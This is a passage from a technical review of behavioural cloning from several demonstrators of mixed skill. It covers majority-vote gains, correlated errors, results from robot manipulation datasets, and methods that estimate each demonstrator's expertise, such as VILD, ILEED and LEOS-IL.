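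A policy that predicts actions in chunks can still switch from one operator's method to another's at the boundary between two chunks. Always taking the most likely action does not rule this out, because when two methods are almost equally likely, a small change in the camera image can change which is more likely. Giving the policy a memory of its recent actions helps if it learns to rely on them. The policy can also fail more subtly by accurately copying one operator's grip and another's placement when that placement only works with the second operator's grip.

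Gandhi and colleagues report a related problem when developers add a few conflicting demonstrations to a larger set and retrain. The new policy follows the original demonstrations for most of an attempt but overfits to the new ones in a few situations, often catastrophically. They say this happens even to policies designed to handle several modes. But their simulated tests used ensembles of simple feed-forward networks, so the results are weaker evidence about mixture or diffusion policies.

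### When a pool beats its members

A policy cloned from several demonstrators can do better than any one of them if it follows the majority. This is an exception to the usual view that a clone can perform only as well as its demonstrator, which *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) states for a policy that copies players of a shooting game. Suppose three experts choose between two actions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The figure rises to 83.7% with five experts and about 92% with eleven. If each expert is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three does worse than a single expert, at 35.2%.

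Cloning does not hold this vote by itself. A policy that fits the data perfectly reproduces the mixture of its demonstrators, and if it then samples from that mixture, it is right 70% of the time, like the average expert. The vote happens when the policy favours the commoner action. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly it does so, by replacing each probability $p$ with

$$\frac{p^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} p(a')^{1/\tau}}.$$

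At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the policy always takes the commonest action.

How much voting helps depends on the kind of mistakes the experts make. If each expert is always wrong in the same 30% of situations, the three-way vote is right in 78.4% of situations, and recording the same three people again changes nothing. If each expert instead errs at random 30% of the time in every situation, the right action will be the most common one in every situation given enough recordings, even from one person, and the policy can be right nearly always.

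Demonstrators also don't influence the policy equally. *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) describes the policy learned by conventional methods as a weighted sum of the individual demonstrators' policies, with each weight determined by how often that person demonstrates. In behaviour cloning, the weight depends on the number of recorded steps, so the slow operators in the nut recordings influenced the policy more than their number would suggest.

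### The clean-up effect

Researchers saw clones outperform the people they learned from well before neural networks became the dominant method. Donald Michie, who coined the term behavioural cloning, and his colleagues called this the clean-up effect after noticing it in pole-balancing experiments. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, report it again for a simulated F-16. An autopilot made of 72 learned behaviours controlled the aircraft more tightly than the person whose flights it had learned from.

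Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, explain how this worked in the flight-simulator experiments by Sammut and colleagues. Three people flew the same plan 30 times each. Their logs contained many spurious actions, some of them corrections for a moment's inattention. The decision-tree program first grew branches to account for these and then pruned away branches that rested on little data. The experimenters pruned harder and harder until the autopilot could no longer fly, and kept the smallest tree that still worked. What remained flew very smoothly. (Pruning does not deserve all the credit, because the autopilot code also averaged successive control values so that the controls could not jump.)

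The experimenters built a separate autopilot for each of the three pilots, because one pilot may hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. Pooling their data could have been dangerous, since the program learned a separate tree for each control. If most of the pooled data showed the throttle left alone and most of it also showed the elevators left alone, each tree could learn to leave its control alone, and nothing would correct the altitude. The clean-up effect in these flights came from removing inconsistencies within each pilot's own flying, so it isn't evidence that disagreements between people cancel out.

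The frequency of this effect is less certain. According to the review of earlier work in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011), successful clones often outperformed the original. But Bratko, who took part in this research, says in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (1997) that this happened "occasionally" in every domain and that the methods did not guarantee a successful clone.

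Bratko also shows that a clone can succeed with a different strategy from the demonstrator's. A student recorded himself balancing a pole on a cart, taking care to demonstrate cleanly, and a learning program produced a tree-based controller that worked. But it reversed the force on the cart about five times as often as he did. A second tree, which Bratko thought captured the student's strategy best, left out the cart's position and speed, although the task was to bring the cart to the middle of the track. Their influence on the student's actions was too irregular, so the program pruned them as noise. Pruning may therefore remove parts of a demonstrator's skill that appear rarely or irregularly.

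### Models of judges

Psychologists found something similar in expert judgment. Lewis Goldberg reported in 1970 that a weighted sum of test scores, fitted to a clinical psychologist's own diagnoses, usually diagnosed patients slightly more accurately than the psychologist had. Robyn Dawes found the same in university admissions. The formula applies the same weights to every case, so it keeps the judge's general policy and drops the effects of tiredness or mood.

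Dawes later found that random weights did about as well as weights fitted to the judge, as long as each had the correct sign. Much of the advantage therefore came from applying any sensible formula consistently, and fairly little from the judge's particular weights. Random weights work for test scores because a higher score nearly always shifts the prediction in the same direction. They are unlikely to work for steering from a camera image, where no single pixel has a correct sign.

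### The chess study

The clearest test of the voting idea uses chess, where ratings measure skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. None received the ratings, the rules or a picture of the board. The networks then played 300 games each against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which they failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

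At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 played at a rating of roughly 1,450 to 1,500, above every player in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they did not beat their limits. Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot outperform the best expert in an idealised version of the problem, where every expert is equally likely to have labelled any position. The policy then reproduces the mixture of experts, so its average reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's reward.

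The gain was concentrated in a few positions. Over 100 games by the 1,000-limit network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This fits the explanation that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

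After about move 15, nearly every position is unique, so the data contain only one person's move for each and there is no majority to learn from. The network can learn a majority choice only across similar positions that it treats as alike. The same is true of a robot's policy, because its camera images are practically never identical.

The network with the 1,500 limit did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players' mistakes were not varied enough, and in positions common enough to measure, players in the higher-limit data did choose more similar moves. But this pattern covers only three networks, and the results don't rule out that networks of this size that are not shown the board simply stop improving near 1,500. *CHSM8* (2026) gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. It took a chess network rated about 1,890 and further trained 14 copies, each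 on the games of one current or historical top player. Although such players are far stronger than 1,890, every copy stayed within 40 points of the original. (Each player left only a few thousand games, which may be too few.) In the same work, the main network played 200 games against the 1,500-limit one, winning 163 and drawing 30. The margin is unsurprising given the 1,500-limit network's weaker training data, but it shows that a network that cancels out errors can still be much weaker than one trained on better play.

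*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by mostly the same researchers, controls the experts' mistakes directly. It simulates experts who write about fictional people and places, each with independent false beliefs. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, a language model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. Experts who are usually wrong can still contribute if their wrong answers differ, because about 20 of 100 votes go to the true answer while the other 80 are spread over many false ones. With only two possible actions, all the errors fall on the same wrong action, so if only 20% of demonstrators take the right action, a policy that picks the most common one will choose wrongly.

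### When most experts share an error

If 60% of the experts make the same mistake, a policy that samples from the mixture makes it 60% of the time. A policy that always takes the commonest action makes it every time. Lowering the temperature is the same operation in both rows of this table:

| Recordings that show the right action | Policy right at $\tau = 1$ | At $\tau = 0.5$ | At $\tau = 0.2$ | Always the commonest action |
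|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 12% | 0% |

Experts usually share errors only in some situations. Suppose a branch hides the stop sign at 10% of junctions, and 30% of drivers stop at those junctions while 80% stop at the others. The average driver is right 75% of the time, while the majority of a very large crowd is right at 90% of junctions and wrong at every one with a branch. *Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of a situation in which most voters are wrong. If shared circumstances make people less reliable but more than half are still right in every situation, the majority still converges on the right answer, only more slowly.

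Shared errors also shrink the crowd. If the correctness of any two voters has correlation $\gamma$, then $n$ voters reduce the random variation in the vote share only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters would. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Recent measurements of correlated errors come from AI models, which may share more errors than people do because they learn from overlapping text. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. Weak members can make a vote less accurate than its best member even when errors are independent, so the 87% is better evidence of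 correlation. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how correlated errors affect votes among agents that are each right 80% of the time. Even with infinitely many agents, a majority vote would still have between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error rate, depending on how strongly the agents' errors correlate. These figures don't show how strongly human demonstrators' errors correlate.

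A pool can partly escape a shared error if the people who know better supply most of the recordings where it matters. Abreu and colleagues work this out for two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be their rewards in a situation, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ their shares of the data there. The mixture's reward is then

$$\tfrac12 (r_a + r_b) + \tfrac12 (r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b).$$

Suppose one driver is right 90% of the time in narrow streets and 50% at roundabouts, a second driver has the reverse rates, and both settings are equally common. A policy trained on equal amounts of data from each driver is right 70% of the time. If each driver instead supplies 80% of the recordings in the setting they are better at, the policy is right 82% of the time, with no change in sampling temperature. Experts who write about their own subject produce this pattern, because they supply more of the data where they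 are better. Robot operators tend to produce the opposite, because slower operators record more steps.

### Noise, bias or conflict

Suppose 100 recordings of cars at one junction contain 70 full stops and 30 rolling ones. Perhaps every driver means to stop but fails three times in ten because of independent lapses of attention. In that case the lapses are noise that cancels out, and a policy that always stops drives better than any driver in the data.

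The same counts would arise if 70% of the drivers always stop and 30% always roll. Recording which driver made each pass would distinguish this case from one in which every driver is inconsistent. The records still wouldn't show whether the drivers who always roll have a wrong belief or a different standard, the same ambiguity as with the doctor who orders few brain scans.

A bias is harder to detect when demonstrators share it. If the branch hid the sign from all of them, the recordings would contain no disagreement. If most of them share the bias, the action counts look the same as if most had acted correctly and a few had been careless, and a policy that always takes the most common action discards the exceptions. Detecting a shared bias requires information from outside the recordings, such as the traffic code or the outcome of each pass.

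Where drivers really hold different standards, a developer can learn from the majority which standard is more common in the data, but not which is right. Averaging their behavior can violate both standards. If one driver keeps to a 30 mph limit and another matches traffic doing 40, a policy trained on both by squared error drives at 35, which breaks the limit and still holds up traffic.

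## How much mixed operators cost in robot experiments

Most of the evidence on how disagreement among real demonstrators affects a policy comes from the robomimic recordings. The operators differ in experience, and the tasks run in simulation, so researchers can train hundreds of policies on different mixtures of recordings and test each one many times.

### One skilled operator against six

Besides the 300 nut recordings from six operators, Mandlekar and colleagues collected 200 from a single experienced operator. They trained several methods on both sets and on parts of the six-operator set. Plain behaviour cloning uses only the current observation, while the recurrent policy also has a short memory. BCQ is a form of offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings and a reward without trying out actions.

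| Recordings used for training | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from one skilled operator | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| 300 from all six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% |
| 100 from the experienced pair | 58.7% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| 100 from the inexperienced pair | 22.0% | 39.3% | 5.3% |
| The experienced and inexperienced pairs together (200) | 46.7% | 73.3% | 15.3% |

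Plain cloning did far worse when trained on six operators than on one, although the six-operator data had 100 more recordings. Cloning with memory lost only six points. The policies trained on six operators also had a slightly easier test, with 25 seconds per attempt instead of 20.

When Mandlekar and colleagues added the inexperienced pair's recordings to the experienced pair's, the success rate of plain cloning fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, but the rate for cloning with memory rose from 66.0% to 73.3%. The rise reflects twice as much data, and training on 200 recordings from the single skilled operator still gave a higher success rate, 84.0%.

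These figures average only three training runs, each scored at its best point in training. Guo and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 24 runs of the memory policy and scored the final version of each. They started with 12, 16, 32 or 40 recordings from the experienced pair and added the same number from the inexperienced pair. The success rate rose every time, and the odds of success within a 100-second limit grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3.4.

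### Why memory may help

Memory lets a policy use what the operator saw or did a moment earlier. With several operators, recent movement can also help indicate whose style the policy is following. For example, when the gripper is just above the nut, an experienced operator keeps moving quickly, while a beginner stops to line up. The position is the same in both cases, so a policy without memory has to choose between moving and waiting at every step, whereas one with memory can continue the approach it has begun.

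The nut results fit this explanation, since memory added about 5 points with one operator and 25 with six. But memory also added 54 points on a long two-arm task that only skilled operators had demonstrated, so its benefits are not specific to mixed data. The network's memory was also reset every ten steps, or half a second, which is too short to retain which side of the nut the gripper had grasped several seconds earlier. Giving the policy the robot's speed does not seem to be enough either, since adding readings of the gripper's velocity and of the arm's joints to the observations cut success by 49% to 88%. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to the extra readings.

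### Offline reinforcement learning on the same data

Offline reinforcement learning estimates how much reward follows each action, so with recordings of mixed quality it can favour the actions that turned out well instead of copying them all. BCQ, one such method, did this successfully with recordings made by a computer agent at different stages of its training. It reached 91.3% on lifting a cube, against 70.7% for cloning with memory. On the human nut recordings, however, BCQ did worse than even plain cloning in every row of the table, and CQL, another established offline method, never got above 5.3%.

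Part of the reason may be that the reward carried little information. Mandlekar and colleagues gave a reward only for completing the task, and Sojib and Begum (2024) point out in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* that all the recordings in the six-operator set end in success. Such a reward can separate fast recordings from slow ones, but not a clean placement from a clumsy one that took as long.

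This can't be the whole explanation, because the methods also did poorly when the reward was informative. One experienced operator recorded the can task twice from each of 100 starting positions, once placing the can correctly and once throwing it out of the robot's reach. A method that learned to ignore the throws should have succeeded nearly every time, as cloning with memory does when it is trained on 100 good recordings. BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time and CQL 6.0%. Cloning with memory, which ignores the reward and copies placements and throws alike, succeeded 70.0% of the time. IRIS, which combines memory with estimates of value, had the best result, 75.3%. All of these methods date from 2021 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones.

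### How many recordings one operator's work is worth

Success rates do not directly tell a team how many recordings to collect. Guo and colleagues therefore measure a data multiple, the ratio between the numbers of recordings that two groups need for equally successful policies. They trained the memory policy on between 12 and 100 nut recordings, with different shares from the inexperienced pair, and fitted a line for each share $p$:

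$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = c_p + \beta \ln N.$$

Here $s$ is the success rate, $N$ is the number of recordings and $\beta$ is a slope that all the lines share. Setting two success rates equal gives the multiple relative to a set from the experienced pair alone:

$$k(p) = \exp\!\left(\frac{c_0 - c_p}{\beta}\right).$$

Within the usual 25-second limit, $k(1)$ was 1.55, so it took about 62 recordings from the inexperienced pair to match 40 from the experienced pair. The shared slope is a simplification, because the sets with inexperienced operators had somewhat flatter lines. This suggests that the multiple grows with the size of the set, so 1.55 may be too low for sets much larger than 100 recordings.

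Guo and colleagues let every attempt run for up to 200 seconds and noted when it first succeeded. They could then score the same policies under several time limits. The table gives $k(1)$ for both tasks, with 95% intervals:

| Time limit | Nut on a peg | Can between bins |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.55 (1.39 to 1.73) | 1.88 (1.72 to 2.07) |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.43) | 1.72 (1.58 to 1.90) |
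| 100 seconds | 1.11 (1.02 to 1.22) | 1.61 (1.48 to 1.77) |
| 200 seconds | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.18) | 1.58 (1.45 to 1.73) |

On the nut task, raising the time limit from 25 to 100 seconds removed about 75% of the gap, measured as the logarithm of $k(1)$, so most of the apparent failure was slowness. The inexperienced pair would sometimes have failed the test themselves, since 13 of their 100 recordings ran past 25 seconds. On the can task, the same change removed only 24% of the gap. The inexperienced operators' can recordings evidently had some other fault that extra time could not make up for.

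Whether slowness matters depends on what the robot is for. Even when allowed 100 seconds, the policies trained on the inexperienced pair's demonstrations placed 26% fewer nuts per unit of working time.

### The extra cost of pooling

If a recording kept its value when pooled with other people's, the multiple for a mixed set would follow from $k(1)$:

$$\frac{1}{k_{\text{add}}(p)} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{k(1)}.$$

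For a half-and-half set at 25 seconds, this gives $0.5 + 0.5/1.55 = 0.82$, so $k_{\text{add}}$ is about 1.22 and the set should need 49 recordings to match 40 from the experienced pair. The measured multiple was 1.37, or about 55 recordings, which is 13% more than predicted (95% interval 6% to 21%). Individual training runs varied a good deal. In one that Guo and colleagues work through, $k(1)$ was 2.07 and the predicted multiple was 1.35, but the measured multiple was 1.68, which is 24% higher.

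This excess stayed between 13% and 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, while the gap between the two pairs shrank as the limit increased. With 100 recordings and a 100-second limit, policies trained half on each pair's recordings succeeded in 47% of attempts, compared with 52% for those trained only on the inexperienced pair's. Replacing half of the inexperienced pair's recordings with better ones therefore made the policy worse. The difference is small, with an interval of 1 to 9 points, but no weighted average of the two pairs' separate results can explain it.

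The length of the recordings seems to explain little of the excess. The slower pair's recordings were longer, so they made up 66% of the training data even when each pair supplied half the recordings. When Guo and colleagues retrained the policies with every recording drawn equally often, the excess was 14%, compared with 15% under standard training on the same runs. They find the excess consistent with an earlier explanation, that operators who work at different speeds give the policy different sequences of actions for the same observation.

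The 13% also understates the effect of mixing operators, because its comparison sets already pool two people each. Pooling even the two experienced operators lowered success at 40 recordings and raised the number of recordings needed by about 40% (interval roughly 17% to 68%). An even mixture of all four operators raised it by about 50%. Most of the increase thus seems to come from adding a second person, even when that person is also experienced.

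The evidence is weaker for the can task and for diffusion policies. On the can task, the excess was 9%, with an interval from 1% to 17%. With a diffusion policy, the excess was about 10% at 25 seconds and 7% at 100 seconds, but both intervals included zero, and the test covered only two dataset sizes and eight runs. When Guo and colleagues reduced the memory policy's data to the same size, its intervals also included zero, so the diffusion test was too small to show whether diffusion policies avoid the problem.

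The diffusion policy clearly showed the effect of slowness. With 100 recordings from the inexperienced pair, it succeeded in 62% of attempts within 25 seconds and 75% within 100 seconds. With the experienced pair's recordings, it succeeded in 75% and 76%. Its 62% was also higher than the 54% that the memory policy reached with the experienced pair's recordings, so for a team with a fixed set of recordings, the choice of policy may matter more than who made them.

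### What the difference is worth in wages

Matching the experienced pair takes 1.55 times as many nut recordings from the inexperienced pair, and each recording takes 1.93 times as long to make. The total recording time is therefore about three times as long, so hiring the inexperienced pair saves money only if they earn less than a third as much per hour. If a team already has 40 recordings from experienced operators and adds 40 from inexperienced ones, the new recordings are worth only about 18 experienced ones because of the excess from pooling, and the break-even wage falls to about a quarter of the experienced operators' wage.

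With a 100-second limit, the break-even wages rise to 47% and 35% of the experienced rate. These calculations count recording time as the only cost and are based on four people. Guo and colleagues' intervals show how much the results vary between training runs on the same recordings, not how much they would vary with other operators.

### What beginners actually do

The robomimic operators may be too competent to represent beginners, since every demonstration in the six-operator set succeeds. In *Demonstration Sidetracks*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 40 passers-by in a university atrium. Each had up to three minutes to practise steering a robot arm with a game controller, then one chance to pick up a jar of toppings and pour them onto ice cream, and 33 succeeded. Two robotics experts replayed the recordings in simulation and marked the parts an efficient demonstration would not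 contain, and a third checked their labels.

Participants made four kinds of detour. They explored the controls, made outright mistakes, paused for a second or more, or moved back and forth to line up with a target. These detours took up about 48% of the recorded time, and the average participant made 14 of them. Many methods for learning from imperfect demonstrations assume that errors are occasional and random, which fits these recordings poorly.

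Fang and colleagues also argue that the detours cluster at particular points in the task, but some of their evidence is weak. They found that 59% of mistakes came within four seconds of a change from one sub-task to the next. An average demonstration lasts 84 seconds and has six of these changes, so four seconds on either side of each could cover more than half of the recording anyway. They also found that 73% of the lining-up movements began and ended within 10 centimetres of a jar or the cup. This is less surprising than it sounds, since the experts labelled a movement as lining up partly because it brought the robot closer to its target.

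Some of the awkwardness came from the equipment. In 75% of the recorded steps in which the robot was moving, participants moved it along or around only one axis, presumably because each button or stick controlled only one direction or rotation. A more experienced person with the same controller might do much the same.

Sojib and Begum recorded 1,200 demonstrations, most of them from 15 people with no robotics experience, to test a method for filtering out bad ones. The beginners made two kinds of errors. Some moved through irrelevant positions but finished the task. For example, one person knocked over a spoon holder but still got the spoon into the cup. Others failed the task, sometimes only at the very end of an otherwise good attempt.

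Neither study measures how much each kind of error harms a policy, but Guo and colleagues' results suggest that policies can learn to hesitate from demonstrations. The two inexperienced operators paused for 5% and 11% of the time in their nut recordings. With policies trained on both operators' recordings, the robot stood still for 22% of the time. Some of the increase probably comes from failed attempts, in which the robot may stay stuck until time runs out.

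### Skill, style and standard

Experience is a rough guide to what an operator's recordings are worth. Guo and colleagues also trained policies on 40 recordings from each of the six operators separately. The multiples below are relative to the average experienced operator, for success within 25 seconds:

| Operator | Typical time the policy needed to succeed | Data multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced A | 7.6 seconds | 1.09 |
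| Experienced B | 11.2 seconds | 0.92 |
| Adequate A | 16.8 seconds | 1.20 |
| Adequate B | 14.1 seconds | 1.58 |
| Inexperienced A | 18.5 seconds | 2.53 |
| Inexperienced B | 18.8 seconds | 1.41 |

With only three training runs per operator, small differences mean little, but the difference between the two inexperienced operators was large. The policies trained on their recordings were equally slow, yet A's recordings were far less useful for training than B's. A lost the nut or had to grasp it again in 24 of 50 recordings and B in 14, though B paused more. Like slowness in general, the pauses could come from a difference in skill, style or standard, and the recordings would look the same in each case.

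Comparing pairs of operators doesn't settle the matter either. Sets that combined Inexperienced A with either experienced operator needed about 30% more recordings than the additive prediction, whereas the set from Experienced B and Inexperienced B needed about 15% fewer. This difference may reflect skill rather than how well the operators' styles fit together, because the prediction treats both inexperienced operators as equally good, and A was much weaker than B. After Guo and colleagues accounted for each operator's separate results and for the extra recordings needed when pooling the two experienced operators, they found no clear further increase for the mixed pairs as a group.

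To separate the causes, an experimenter would have to change one at a time. The same operator could record the task before and after a month of practice, with two different grips, or under instructions that allow the nut to touch the peg and instructions that forbid it. None of these studies did this. Detecting a conflict of standards would also need a different score.

### Consistent demonstrations from a planner

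Researchers have more control over demonstrations when a computer generates them. *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used planning programs as demonstrators. In the main task, two simulated robot arms must turn a cylinder 60 centimetres wide through 180 degrees, changing their grip along the way.

One planner, a rapidly exploring random tree, picks random intermediate positions and builds a branching set of movements until a branch reaches the goal. It finds solutions reliably, but they wander, and sometimes the cylinder moves away from the goal for a while. The other planner always moves the cylinder towards the goal and changes grip only when an arm can turn no further. Zhu and colleagues trained the same kind of diffusion policy on both planners' demonstrations and tested each policy from 100 starting positions:

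| Demonstrations | Random-tree planner | Direct planner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 99% |
| 500 | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 100% |

Even a diffusion policy needs enough examples of each way of acting to learn it. With the random-tree planner, the chance of a change of grip was close to even through most of the task, so a small set of demonstrations contained little information about when to change grip. The policy trained on the direct planner's demonstrations also worked on real arms, in 18 of 20 attempts.

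NYU Tandon's *New Research Suggests Consistency, Not Complexity, Is the Key to Teaching Robots*, a news release on the study, concludes more broadly that more data is not always better. The table supports this only in part, because the random-tree policy's success rate doubled between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations before it stopped improving. Fifty times as much inconsistent data still did not make up for the lack of consistency.

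Consistent demonstrations can also leave gaps in the training data. For a second task, turning a cube with a robot hand, Zhu and colleagues built the demonstrations from a small library of prepared movements to keep them alike. The trained policy succeeded in 62.5% of attempts on the real hand, and it failed most often when the cube landed in a position that was not in the training data. They did not train a policy on random-tree demonstrations of this task, so success rates can be compared only for the cylinder task.

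Both planners aimed for the same stated position of the cylinder, so their standards did not conflict. The comparison does not separate skill from style, because the direct planner's demonstrations were shorter, more purposeful and more alike. Testing a planner that took the same roundabout route every time would help to separate the two, but Zhu and colleagues do not report such a test.

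## Estimating each demonstrator's skill without quality labels

In the nut experiments, researchers knew in advance which operators were experienced. A company that buys recordings from thousands of contractors usually doesn't know this, but it knows who made each recording. Several methods use the demonstrators' identities to estimate each one's skill while learning a policy from the same recordings.

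The idea comes from research on crowd-sourced labels. Suppose three people sort the same pictures into cats and dogs. Anna and Ben agree on 90% of the pictures, and Carl agrees with each of them on 60%. If their mistakes are independent and each of them is right more often than not, we can work out without checking any pictures that Anna and Ben are each right about 95% of the time and Carl about 61%.

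The method treats each demonstrator's skill, or expertise level, as a hidden variable and fits it together with the policy. It can't rely on counting how often demonstrators agree, because they rarely face exactly the same situation. Demonstrators whose actions match the policy are rated as more skilled, and their actions get more weight in fitting the policy. The skill estimates depend heavily on how the method models poor actions.

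### Skill as the size of a person's errors

VILD, the method of Tangkaratt and colleagues, assumes that every demonstrator intends the best action $a^*$ but carries it out with a random error:

$$a = a^* + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, C_i).$$

$C_i$ is the variance of demonstrator $i$'s errors, so a small $C_i$ means high skill. Sagheb and Losey also describe actions as an intention plus an error, but they choose the allowance for error by hand, whereas VILD estimates it for each demonstrator.

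When Tangkaratt and colleagues fitted such a model as a plain prediction problem, the policies coped fairly well with bad recordings but performed poorly because their small errors compounded. VILD therefore also infers a reward and trains the policy on it in a simulator. The reward helps it to guess what each demonstrator intended. Suppose the inferred reward for a steering value is $-\tfrac12 (a^* - m)^2$, so that $m$ is the best value. The average guess at the intended action is then

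$$\frac{a + C_i\, m}{1 + C_i}.$$

If $m$ is 0 and the recorded value is 0.5, the guess for a steady driver with $C_i = 0.25$ is 0.4, close to the recording. For an erratic driver with $C_i = 4$, the guess is 0.1, so VILD treats most of the swerve as error. A penalty on large variances keeps VILD from treating every action as a mistake.

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested VILD with ten simulated demonstrators, all copies of one trained policy with different amounts of added noise. In a running task called HalfCheetah, VILD scored 4,559 and the best competing method scored 1,244. Much of this lead came from drawing more training examples from the demonstrators with the smallest estimated errors. Without this weighted sampling, VILD scored 1,848. In another test, the noise also varied over time, which VILD's model does not allow for. The full method scored 4,394, but without weighted sampling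 it scored 1,159, below the best competing method's 2,664.

VILD ranked the demonstrators accurately when their noise matched its assumption. It also estimated the size of their errors well, except for the least skilled demonstrators. Tangkaratt and colleagues left out demonstrators who are equally good but work in different ways.

### Skill that depends on the situation

One operator may be good at grasping and another at placing. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, therefore let skill vary with the situation. Their method, ILEED, gives each situation $s$ a list of numbers $f(s)$ for the skills it requires, and each demonstrator a list $\omega_i$ for the skills they have. The expertise level is

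$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s) \cdot \omega_i\big),$$

where the dot multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. If there is a fixed set of $n$ possible actions, the demonstrator's choices follow

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\, \pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{n},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. An unskilled person thus picks at random, with every action equally likely. For continuous actions, ILEED widens the bell curves of the best policy as skill falls. It fits the policy and both lists of numbers at once, by making the recorded actions as probable as possible, and needs no simulator.

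In a small example from Beliaev and colleagues, the best policy in one situation chooses the first of three actions 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. One demonstrator follows this policy. The other, whose expertise level there is about one seventh, chooses the first action 40% of the time and the others 30% each. Ordinary cloning on equal amounts of data from each demonstrator averages the two and chooses the first action 60% of the time, while ILEED recovers the 80%. It can do so because adding randomness to the first demonstrator's choices can produce the second's, but not the reverse.

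However, the first action is the most common in all of these distributions. Uniform noise never changes which action is most common, so with enough recordings, a cloned policy that always takes the most common action would do as well here without estimating skill. If ILEED's assumption about errors is right, estimating skill should help mainly when recordings are scarce or when the policy samples its actions.

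The recordings may also not determine the absolute level of skill. Suppose one driver stops at a junction 90% of the time and another 80%. The same choices would be predicted if the best policy were always to stop and the drivers' expertise levels were 0.8 and 0.6, or if the best policy were to stop 90% of the time and the levels were 1 and 0.75. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy is unique under certain conditions, including that the skills each situation requires are known in advance and overlap between situations.

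### What ILEED gained from human recordings

Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on the nut recordings, using a single expertise level for each operator because letting it vary did not help. The comparison figures come from Mandlekar and colleagues' policy with memory:

| Recordings used for training | Cloning with memory | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced pair | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Adequate pair | 45.3% | 53.3% |
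| Inexperienced pair | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Experienced and inexperienced pairs | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| All six operators | 78.0% | 78.0% |

The table is weak evidence that ILEED's gains came from estimating skill. Gains from recognising the better operators should be largest where the operators differ most, but ILEED gained about seven points with the experienced pair, whose recordings Guo and colleagues found to be of similar value, and nothing with all six operators. Each figure averages only three training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and the larger sets may also leave less room for improvement.

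A chess experiment tested the skill estimates more directly. Beliaev and colleagues sorted Lichess players into five groups by rating and trained ILEED on their endgames with only kings and pawns, without revealing the ratings. The estimated expertise levels were 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.933 and 0.933, from the weakest group to the strongest. The order was correct, although the top two groups differed by only 0.0001. The learned policy played badly, losing the equivalent of 3.3 pawns per move on average, compared with 4.0 for ordinary cloning.

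Letting skill vary with the situation clearly helped in one test with simulated demonstrators. An agent had to complete three small tasks in a row. Each of the three demonstrators was expert at one task and acted almost entirely at random in the others. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. Its score fell to 0.19 with one fixed expertise level per demonstrator, and to 0.10 without the demonstrators' identities. ILEED assumes that mistakes are random, which was true of these demonstrators but often isn't true of people, as the detours in Fang and colleagues' ice-cream study suggest.

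### Learning quality from who acted

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop the assumption that poor actions are random. Their method, LEOS-IL, assumes that there is one good way of behaving and one bad way, and that demonstrators differ only in how they mix the two:

$$P_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\, P_{\text{good}}(s,a) + (1 - \alpha_i)\, P_{\text{bad}}(s,a).$$

$P_i(s,a)$ is the probability that a pair drawn from demonstrator $i$'s recordings consists of situation $s$ and action $a$. The expertise level $\alpha_i$ is the share of demonstrator $i$'s pairs that are good. Bad behaviour can be as regular as good behaviour. For example, a demonstrator may always close the gripper too early. LEOS-IL's input includes who made each recording, but not the expertise levels or which pairs are good.

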